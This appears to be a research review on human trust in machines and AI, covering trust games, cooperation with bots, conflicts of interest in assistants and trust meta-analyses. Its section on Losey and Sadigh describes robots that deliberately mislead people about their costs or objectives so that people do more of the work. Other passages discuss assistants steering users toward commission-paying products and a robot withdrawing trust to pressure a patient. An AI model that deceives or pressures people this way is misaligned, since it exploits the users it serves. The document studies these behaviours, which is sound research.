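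| | Stakes | What people knew about the machine's payoff | Trust in a human | Trust in the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Bonus of up to $0.50 | Only the rules of the game | 6.8 coins | 7.2 coins |
| Schniter and colleagues, robot alone | $10 | Nobody received what it kept | $6.01 | $6.11 |
| Schniter and colleagues, robot with beneficiary | $10 | Another participant received what it kept | $6.01 | $6.18 |
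| Karpus and colleagues | Bonus of up to $2 | It would be sensitive to points, as people are | 74% trusted | 78% trusted |
| Dvorak and colleagues | 5 units, convertible to pounds | The person it acted for received it | 74% trusted | 62% trusted |

Only ChatGPT received clearly less trust than a human. This may be because Dvorak and colleagues asked each person to choose once for a human partner and once for ChatGPT, which encourages people to treat the two differently, while the other studies gave each person one kind of partner. People may also have already had opinions about ChatGPT, since it was a named product. The small sample used by Karpus and colleagues does not explain the difference between studies, because the margin of error around their result excludes a fall of 12 percentage points.

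The participants' caution was justified. ChatGPT often trusted others in this game but returned little when others trusted it. Participants could not have learned this from playing, because they got no feedback during the experiment.

Many other recent trust games with language models have no human trustor. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compares three chatbots' play with people's. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses the game to infer a model's prior about how trustworthy others are, and explores using the most human-like model as a stand-in for the public. Such a stand-in could suggest hypotheses about how people would react to a machine's incentives, but confirming them would require human participants.

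### Do people cooperate in return?

People trust machines much more often than they treat them well. Karpus and colleagues compared the two behaviors by also having people play the second role in the trust game, and by running three games in which both players chose at the same time.

| | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
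| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from AI as from humans in every game. They cooperated less with AI mainly where they could profit by exploiting a cooperative partner. In the stag hunt, where someone who expects cooperation earns most by cooperating, the difference was not significant. The gap for players who moved second is far too large to be chance. The gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are less certain, because they are significant only in one-sided tests.

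In another of their games, the player could be sure the partner had been kind, because it had taken a risk that could not earn it anything extra. The player then either took $2 or left $1 for each side. 43% of players shared with a human partner, and 22% shared with an AI. Those who exploited an AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

These people responded to their own incentives and gave little weight to the machine's payoff. That was sensible when nobody received the AI's earnings, and it does not suggest that they distrusted the AI. The driver could pull out in front of a self-driving car because she trusts it to brake for her.

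Repetition can restore some cooperation, because exploiting a partner now may cost money later. In the coin entrustment game, the algorithm retaliated after two betrayals in a row, which may be why people cooperated with the "robot" as much as with the "human". But Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* describes research that found a trade-off, even in a repeated game, between disclosing that a partner is a bot and getting people to cooperate with it. Similarly, Dvorak and colleagues found that participants in single games who did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved as if they were dealing with a person, even though they expected others to delegate often.

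People also have less to gain socially from treating a machine well than from treating a person well. In another study, Makovi and colleagues let a "helper" share money with a beneficiary while others watched. Of the human helpers, 86% shared with a human and 59% with a bot. Sharing with a human increased what a trustor later sent the helper by 54 percentage points, compared with 36 for sharing with a bot. Observers punished 48% of helpers who refused to share with a human and 27% of those who refused to share with a bot.

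Bots that shared with humans gained less trust than humans who did the same (45 points against 54). Trustors may have seen a bot's generosity as weaker evidence of how it would treat them. In line with this, fewer trustors mentioned what the helper's behaviour signalled when the helper was a bot. Perceived norms also seem to matter. Trustors who thought most people agreed that helpers should share rewarded sharing more, and telling people about the actual consensus narrowed the gap between humans and bots under some conditions.

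### Does a machine's failure feel like betrayal?

Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that people want better odds from a person than from a lottery. One way to model this betrayal aversion is to add an amount *b* to the trustor's loss when she feels betrayed. The driver in Kreps's game then breaks even when the probability of a safe product is (5 + *b*)/(15 + *b*). If she sees a fault as bad luck, *b* is 0 and she needs a one-in-three chance of a safe product. If being cheated hurts as much as losing another 5, she needs a one-in-two chance. People averse to betrayal should therefore trust a machine more than a person with the same record, as long as they see the machine's failures as accidents. If they learn that the company skimped on tests to save money, the same failures might feel like betrayal, and they might stop using the machine even though it had become no less reliable.

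The games give this prediction little support. In the experiment by Schniter and colleagues, the robot whose earnings went to nobody was close to a lottery with human odds, so betrayal aversion should have led people to invest more in it than in humans. They invested only 10 cents more, and the data are consistent with a difference of about a dollar in either direction. People were less angry when a robot returned too little than when a human did. The standardised association between their losses and their anger was 0.60 with a human trustee, and 0.28 and 0.42 with the two robots.

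Generosity may have hidden the effect, since a gift to a robot that works for no one benefits nobody. In Cox's experiment, generosity seemed to account for about 60% of what people sent. If that part had vanished, investment in the robot would have fallen to about $2.40, and betrayal aversion would have had to offset the drop almost exactly. It seems more likely that people had other reasons to invest. Schniter and colleagues suggest that one was curiosity about how trustworthy others are, which a robot that copied human choices could satisfy equally well.

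People trusted ChatGPT less than humans, contrary to the prediction, but they also rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative. Their lower expectation of getting their money back may have outweighed any relief at avoiding betrayal. A better test would repeat Bohnet and Zeckhauser's question by asking people for the lowest odds they would accept when a person, a machine or a lottery decides.

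### Incentive or label?

Most of these comparisons changed who made the decision. When Dvorak and colleagues replaced a person with ChatGPT, a person still received the money and the gain from betrayal stayed the same. The 12-point fall in trust is therefore a response to the machine, or to the label "AI", rather than to a change in incentives. The same is true of the difference between the "robot" and "human" opponents in the coin entrustment game.

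The two robots used by Schniter and colleagues come closer to a test of incentives, because a person profited from what one of them kept. This had no detectable effect on investment ($6.18 against $6.11), but it did affect how people felt. Those who invested less felt guiltier when a person stood to gain from their investment (a standardised coefficient of −0.32), but not when nobody did (−0.004). Investors had noticed who would benefit, but they had little reason to invest differently. Incentives help to predict what a trustee will do, and these investors could predict it better from knowing that both robots copied human repayments.

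In a later version of their trust game, Karpus and colleagues told some players that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, so the institution would gain an extra 60 cents if the AI betrayed the player. These players still expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, which suggests that they either ignored the institution's interest or thought it too small to matter. But the comparison group run at the same time was not told that the AI would be sensitive to outcomes, so the two groups differed in more than the institution's stake.

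Razin and Feigh's 34 scenarios varied the machine's payoffs, and the trustee's own control was among the better predictors of trust. This is the most direct sign that incentives affect reliance, but people had the payoff tables in front of them, and the decision tree used in the analysis predicted new choices poorly.

People may also react to things that don't change their payoffs. In *The Emotional Dilemma*, Becker, Rueda and colleagues (2023) had 41 people play the coin entrustment game with a robot that either showed happiness and sadness or stayed neutral. The emotional robot received 6.4 coins on average and the neutral one 6.9, and people returned the emotional robot's coins less often (71% against 82%). The published tests appear to treat every round as independent evidence, although each person played 16 rounds. With only about 20 people in each group, a difference of half a coin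 could easily be chance. By contrast, emotional cues raised cooperation with artificial agents almost to human levels in an experiment by de Melo and colleagues, as described in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*.

### Conflicts of interest

Suppose an assistant buys a kettle for its user. The best kettle is worth 10 to her after she pays for it and another is worth 4, but the seller of the second pays the assistant's maker a commission of 3. If choosing for herself is worth 7 after accounting for the effort, she should delegate when the chance that the assistant buys the best kettle is above one half. The commission gives the maker a reason to have the assistant buy the worse one. She can learn from a notice that the maker "may earn a commission" that this incentive exists, but not how large it is or whether the maker has acted on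 it.

To test whether people respond to an assistant's commission, an experimenter could give everyone the same assistant with the same record and tell only some of them about the commission. If fewer of those people delegated, the commission would be the reason. Comparing a sponsored assistant with an unsponsored one would not show this if their recommendations also differed, because users might be reacting to worse advice. The experimenter should also vary the size of the commission, since people might be wary of any mention of money.

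Research on human advisers suggests that disclosure may not be enough. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in 2005 that advisers gave *more* biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest, and that the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A chatbot might not become more biased after a disclosure, but its users could still discount its advice too little.

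Liability would change the incentive itself. In Kreps's game, skimping earns the company an extra 5. If a court would make it pay damages *D* with probability *q*, the company would do better not to skimp once *qD* is above 5. If the probability is one in ten, damages must be above 50. A driver who knew only that the company was liable could not tell whether the expected damages were high enough to deter skimping, and one who had never heard of the law would have no reason to trust the car more because of it.

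### How a robot could exploit trust

When people aren't told a machine's incentives, they have to infer them from its behaviour, and the machine may be able to behave in ways that mislead them. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives the example of a person and a robot setting a table. They have two turns, and on each turn only one of them can carry plates, up to two at once. Each plate on the table adds 1 to both payoffs. Carrying *n* plates in one trip subtracts 0.2*n*² from the robot's payoff or 0.25*n*² from the person's, depending on who carries them.

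If the person knows the robot's costs, the robot carries two plates on each turn and she carries none. If she doesn't know them, the robot can do better by carrying one plate and then stopping.

| | Person knows the robot's costs | Robot misleads a trusting person |
|---|---|---|
| Robot carries | 2, then 2 | 1, then 0 |
| Person carries | 0, then 0 | 0, then 2 |
| Plates on the table | 4 | 3 |
| Robot's payoff | 2.4 | 2.8 |
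| Person's payoff | 4 | 2 |

The trick works because the person reasons sensibly from the false assumption that the robot isn't trying to influence her. If carrying *n* plates in one trip costs the robot *cn*², a second plate adds 3*c*, so a robot that wasn't trying to influence her would bring two plates whenever *c* was below one third. When it brings one, she concludes that *c* lies between one third and 1. If she had no reason to favour any value beforehand, her average estimate is two thirds, more than three times the true figure, and she carries the next two plates herself. The robot gains 0.4 and she loses 2.

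To avoid being misled, she needs both suspicion and independent information about how much of a burden carrying is for the robot. The robot gains by misleading her whenever 3 − *c* is greater than 4 − 8*c*, which means *c* is above one seventh. If she works this out, she lowers her estimate only to four sevenths, which is still high enough that she carries the plates. If she also has good reason to think that carrying is a small burden for the robot, the trick fails and the robot carries all four. A trusting person with the same background knowledge is still misled.

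Losey and Sadigh also had 10 people balance a simulated pendulum with a robot. In some trials, the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get people more involved. In those trials, people did more of the balancing, and their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 out of 7, although that was one of its goals. The study is small, but it shows that a robot's actions can give people a false idea of its objective. This need not harm them, since in a simulation of a person and a robot pushing a table, both did better when the robot was misleading. Losey and Sadigh suggest using the method in rehabilitation, where robots can help patients too much.

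### Does trust need reciprocity?

Zonca and Sciutti (2021), in *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?*, argue that people's trust in a robot may depend on how much the robot trusts them, as well as on incentives and reliability. Among humans, they say, reciprocity became a norm because everyone knows that cheating brings short-term gains and cooperation brings long-term ones. People often have only a vague idea of what drives a robot, so they may not know whether it can reciprocate.

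In one experiment, people and an iCub robot made perceptual judgements and signalled how far they trusted each other's answers. The robot was extremely accurate. When it showed great trust in its human partners, they took this as a sign of incompetence and did not learn from the robot. Yet they were unwilling to reveal their distrust if they expected to work with it again. Reciprocity affected the trust they expressed, but their private opinion of the robot moved in the opposite direction. A study that measured only what they told the robot would have missed this difference.

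In single encounters, trust does not seem to need reciprocity. In experiments by Karpus and colleagues, people trusted an AI as readily as they trusted a human, even though most participants whom the AI trusted did not repay that trust. Reciprocity may matter more in long relationships, such as those with care robots, but one-off games cannot test this.

Zonca and Sciutti suggest that an assistive robot might sometimes withdraw its trust from a patient who does not trust it, to encourage her to trust it again. This would give her an incentive to show trust without any evidence that the robot deserved it. If she doubted the robot because it had nearly dropped her, withdrawing trust would pressure her to ignore a good reason for caution.

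## Does this explain more than perceived reliability does?

The view that trust follows perceived reliability is compatible with much of the evidence on incentives. On this view, what a carmaker stands to gain or lose matters only as a clue to how well its cars will work, and the cars' past performance is usually a better clue. Lee and See's review contains the most developed version of this view, which is harder to refute than the claim that people simply count errors.

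### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three bases of trust. *Performance* is what a machine does, including how reliably it does it. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it. A driver might know that her car has completed 500 journeys without a fault, that it uses cameras to detect the road, and that its designers meant it for motorways. She can use one kind of knowledge to fill gaps in another. For example, she can expect trouble in fog before she has driven in it because she knows about the cameras.

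There is some evidence that both performance and process affect trust. On process, Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between an AI system's explainability and people's trust in it. On performance, Lee and See cite an experiment in which people responded to the reliability they perceived. They reacted more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect.

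According to Lee and See, people may reason about such information, judge the machine by the category it seems to belong to, or react emotionally, and emotion has the most influence. They accept that weighing gains and losses is a useful standard for how much someone *ought* to trust, but they doubt that trust usually develops this way, since even experts seldom compare all their options. This is a fair objection to treating Razin and Feigh's formulas as a description of a driver's thoughts, but a weaker one to using them for prediction, because a formula can predict people's choices even if they didn't calculate anything.

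Social considerations may matter less with machines. Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and let them hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, which some participants believed was another person. Trust was more closely related to handing over control when people knew the controller was automatic. When they thought it was human, their choice also depended on how trustworthy they believed they seemed to others.

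### Does "purpose" already include incentives?

In trust between people, purpose includes benevolence, shared values and whether the other party has a "motive to lie". Lee and See tabulate 14 earlier accounts of trust, most of them about people. Thirteen include something they classify as purpose, and the same number include performance. They also cite an experiment in which trust declined substantially when a binding contract was removed. A fine or a commission can therefore count as evidence about purpose in their model. They expect trust based on understanding motives to be less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone.

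The idea becomes narrower when they apply it to machines. They argue that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, and that operators who know what the designers intended will tend to trust the machine to achieve those goals. In a paper mill, those are probably the operator's goals too. But a car's designers may also have wanted to sell its owner roadside meals, and a driver who knows this understands the car's purpose but has no more reason to trust it.

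Lee and See's model therefore allows for incentives but does not specify how much they should matter. The payoff models quantify both the trustee's temptation and the confidence the trustor needs. Most research on trust in machines has not tested whether this precision helps to predict behaviour.

### What the meta-analyses measured

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combines the results of earlier studies of trust in robots. Of the 29 studies found, 10 were usable for correlations and 11 for experimental effects. The experimental figures below are differences between groups, measured in standard deviations.

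| Factor | Correlation with trust | Experimental effect |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Robot's other attributes, such as personality | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Environment, including the team and task | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Characteristics of the person | 0.09 | −0.02 |

Performance had the largest effect on both measures, which is the main quantitative support for the reliability view. But the experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies. The correlations also varied widely between studies, and sampling error explains only about 3% of that variation. A correlation of 0.34 means that performance accounts for about 12% of the variance in trust, though it doesn't follow that incentives explain the rest.

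Hancock and colleagues could not have found an effect of incentives, because their 21 secondary search terms included "failure rate", "workload" and "robot personality" but nothing about payoffs, commitment or control over the outcome. They did recommend that future studies use trust games, since nearly all the existing ones had asked for people's opinions once, after a single interaction.

Two later meta-analyses kept the same broad division between the person, the machine and the context. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) added further factors for robots. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) drew on 65 articles and found that all three categories predicted trust in AI, as did reliability and human-likeness in particular. Neither includes the trustee's incentives among its main categories. Peter Hancock, who worked on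 both, presented the AI results at a workshop in 2021 (*Trust in AI*). He called the rigorous research "threadbare" and suggested that teamwork and context were the most neglected areas. He also warned that the model could be used to increase trust "even in Malevolent Systems". If so, the same factors can raise trust whether or not a system serves the people who trust it.

A newer and larger meta-analysis, in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025), comes closer to measuring intent. It combined 592 effect sizes from 120 studies. Trust correlated at 0.70 with the AI's perceived ability, 0.27 with its perceived benevolence and 0.20 with its perceived integrity. Trust correlated at only 0.24 with performance, a category that covers accuracy and perceived usefulness.

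The figure for ability probably overstates its influence on trust. A typical ability item is that the AI is "very capable and proficient", and a typical trust item is that the person is "confident in the system". Someone who agrees with one will usually agree with the other, whatever caused either belief. The lower figure for benevolence is also hard to interpret, because Yu defines benevolence as wanting to do good to the trustor "aside from an egocentric profit motive". This definition excludes a company that tests its software only to avoid a fine. The riskiness of the task was also coded and had almost no correlation with trust (0.03), but riskiness concerns what the trustor might lose, not what the trustee might gain.

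*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) sorts 21 studies by what made people vulnerable and, unusually, codes economic games as a separate category. The average effect on trust was 0.49 where people were unsure of the robot's competence and 0.26 in economic games. The researchers conclude that building trust depends on improving robots' performance.

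Their data don't support that conclusion. The differences between categories could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). More importantly, the categories describe the situation, not what the experimenters changed. In the studies where people were unsure of the robot's competence, most experimenters varied things like its gaze, its voice or whether it made vulnerable comments. So the 0.49 is mostly not an effect of reliability, and the 0.26 is mostly not an effect of incentives.

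Control has received slightly more attention. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 effect sizes from over 119,000 people, codes how far humans remain involved in what the AI does. This involvement is close to the ability to step in, but the meta-analysis measures acceptance of AI and does not capture how much of a person's payoff depends on the machine.

### What trust questionnaires ask

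Razin and Feigh published a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires in 2024, partly because researchers kept giving new names to old factors. They mapped the terms used in well-established questionnaires onto one another. Commitment and incentives might also appear under other names, so it helps to check what some common questionnaires contain.

The trust scale that AI researchers use most has 12 items and was published by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues in 2000 for automation. Seven items measure trust and five measure distrust, and its creators treated these as opposite ends of one scale. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) had 1,485 people rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found that two separate factors fitted the answers better than one. The items about deception and suspicious intent are on the distrust side. Someone could therefore consider a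 system dependable and still suspect its motives, and a single average would hide the difference. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction report distrust.

The Human-Computer Trust Scale has nine items on four subjects: competence, benevolence, perceived risk and structural assurance. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) defines perceived risk partly by the chance that a system will behave opportunistically, and structural assurance as a belief that legal, contractual or physical safeguards support its use. The first is close to temptation and the second to Yamagishi's assurance. Benevolence means acting in the user's interest even without an obligation or a reward. The scale can therefore distinguish a driver who relies on a company's goodwill from one who relies on the regulator, as long as researchers report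 the four parts separately instead of the usual single average.

None of these items measures payoff commitment, because they measure people's beliefs about a system, not how much its owner would gain or lose. A researcher could still use them to test whether changing the owner's payoffs affects beliefs about competence, goodwill or safeguards.

Beltrão and colleagues also propose cut-off scores for when trust is too low or too high, based on 938 people's views of facial recognition by police and of biometric payments. They treat complete trust as a warning sign. But they set these cut-offs by matching scores to phrases such as "I mostly trust it", not by how well either system works, so a high score alone cannot show that someone trusts a system more than its record justifies.

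### When is reliance appropriate?

Researchers on AI advice increasingly study behaviour rather than trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, rather than accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejecting correct advice (under-reliance). They found that researchers still disagree about how to measure appropriate reliance. Attempts to improve it helped in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six.

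Judging reliance by whether the advice was correct leaves out the payoffs. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and the user cannot tell its good advice from its bad. Following correct advice earns her $1, following wrong advice costs her $9, and ignoring advice earns and costs her nothing. She would lose $1 on average each time she followed the advice, so she should ignore it. But if she ignores it 100 times, the usual measure will count about 80 of those decisions as under-reliance.

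It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as correct. An assistant may recommend a hotel as clean and close to the station while leaving out a cheaper one that pays no commission. Every statement is accurate, but the recommendation is worse for the user. Another January 2026 review, Banczyk and Dibbern's *The Architecture of AI-Trust*, covers 57 studies and tries to combine the cognitive and emotional bases of trust in one framework. That would help organise the research, but a conflict of interest is a fact about the situation, and people may not think or feel anything about it until someone points it out.

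John Lee himself has come to think that calibration is too narrow a goal. In a 2023 review, Erin Chiou and Lee argued that research on matching trust to capability neglects the relations between people and increasingly capable automation. What matters more, in their view, is whether the automation responds to people and helps to resolve conflicting goals. They describe trusting as a process with four elements, which can be illustrated by a driver who is late for work in a car that slows down to save its battery:

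- The *decision situation* is what each of them can do and what each is trying to achieve. Here, their goals conflict.
- *Semiotics*, the study of signs, covers how each shows what it is doing. The car displays a message, and the driver presses the accelerator.
- The *interaction sequence* is who acts when, and how each responds to the other's last move.
- *Strategy* is how each adapts over many such exchanges. The car might start asking before it slows down on weekday mornings.

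A driver whose trust is perfectly calibrated would know exactly how often the car slows down but would still be late. Chiou and Lee's account resembles interdependence theory, since both start from what each party wants. But their framework comes from a literature review and reports no effect sizes, so it gives a reason to study incentives but does not show that they affect trust.

### Where the predictions differ

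The views make different predictions in three kinds of case. "Record alone" below stands for the narrow view that only past reliability matters.

| Case | Record alone | Lee and See's three bases | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rate, but the company now gains by skimping on tests | No change | Less trust, if the driver sees the gain as evidence of purpose | Less reliance, if the company can still change what it does |
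| Same payoffs, but a worse record | Less trust | Less trust | Less reliance, if the record lowers her estimate of the car |
| A sound car whose maker's interests conflict with hers | Full trust | Good performance, doubtful purpose | Depends on what the conflict could cost her |

Payoff models do badly on the second case unless they include a probability. Razin and Feigh's control measures and Gottman's index contain only payoffs, so they predict no change when a machine starts to fail. Yet people in the simulated emergency abandoned a robot that had guided them badly, although the stakes had not changed. McKenna and colleagues also include an experiment in which 100 people played an economic game with a machine partner. Those told it had a good reputation trusted it more than those told it had a bad one (effect size 0.50).

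In the third case, a defender of reliability can reply that the driver should count every unnecessary toll as a failure. If her car takes toll roads because its maker earns a commission, its record will then look poor. This reply works when she can see the tolls and knows the other routes. It fails when the harm is hidden, as with the hotel she never hears about, or hasn't happened yet, because she can then learn something from the maker's incentive that she can't learn from any record.

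The same reasoning shows when incentives should matter in the first case. Suppose the driver in Kreps's game can find out after each update whether the company tested it properly. Before she has any results, she puts the chance of proper testing at 90% if a fine makes skimping unprofitable, and at 30% if skimping pays. She gives this first guess the same weight as ten observations and averages it with what she sees. If the company tests 90% of its updates, her estimates will be as follows.

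| Updates observed | Her estimate with the fine | Her estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 30% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 190 | 90% | 87% |

Her break-even probability is one third, so the incentive changes her decision only at the start. After ten updates she should subscribe either way. An experiment that gives people a long record could therefore find no effect of incentives even if the payoff models describe people's reasoning exactly.

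The views differ most clearly when an incentive changes after a long record. If the government repeals the fine after 190 updates, a driver who relies on the record will keep her subscription. A driver who thinks the company behaved well because of the fine has little reason to expect the record to continue, so she may return to an estimate of about 30% and cancel.

### An experiment to separate them

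A researcher could test this by letting people delegate a task to a machine that earns them $1 when it works and costs them $4 when it fails. Not delegating earns them nothing, so they should delegate if the machine's chance of working is above 80%. Some people see a record of nine successes in ten, and others see seven in ten. The researcher then announces a payment to the machine's owner, either for every success or for every failure. Half the participants learn that the owner can still change the software, and the other half learn that the owner locked it before hearing about the payment. Everyone estimates the chance of success and then decides whether to delegate.

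If people consider only the software's record, paying its owner for failures will make no difference. If they care about their expected payoff, the payment should put them off only when the owner can still change the software, and only as far as it lowers their estimates of its reliability. If the payment puts them off even when the software can't be changed and their estimates stay the same, they are reacting to the owner's motives as such. Lee and See's idea of purpose could explain that reaction, but a simple payoff model could not.

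Existing studies cover parts of this design. Schniter and colleagues used two robots that copied human repayments, which is much like fixing the software, so the expected-payoff view correctly predicts that people would invest about equally in both. But neither robot's conduct could respond to the incentive, so the study tested only the half of the design where the view predicts no difference. Razin and Feigh's scenarios varied the trustee's payoffs but gave people no record to go by, and the maze experiments did the reverse. McKenna and colleagues list an investment game in which a robot's payouts were fair or unfair, but unfair payouts change both what people earn and what they learn about the robot.

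The full experiment would need about 700 participants to detect a fall in delegation from 70% to 60% when the owner profits from failure. Showing that the fall is ten percentage points larger when the owner can still change the software would take about 2,800, far more than took part in any of the trust games with robots described so far.
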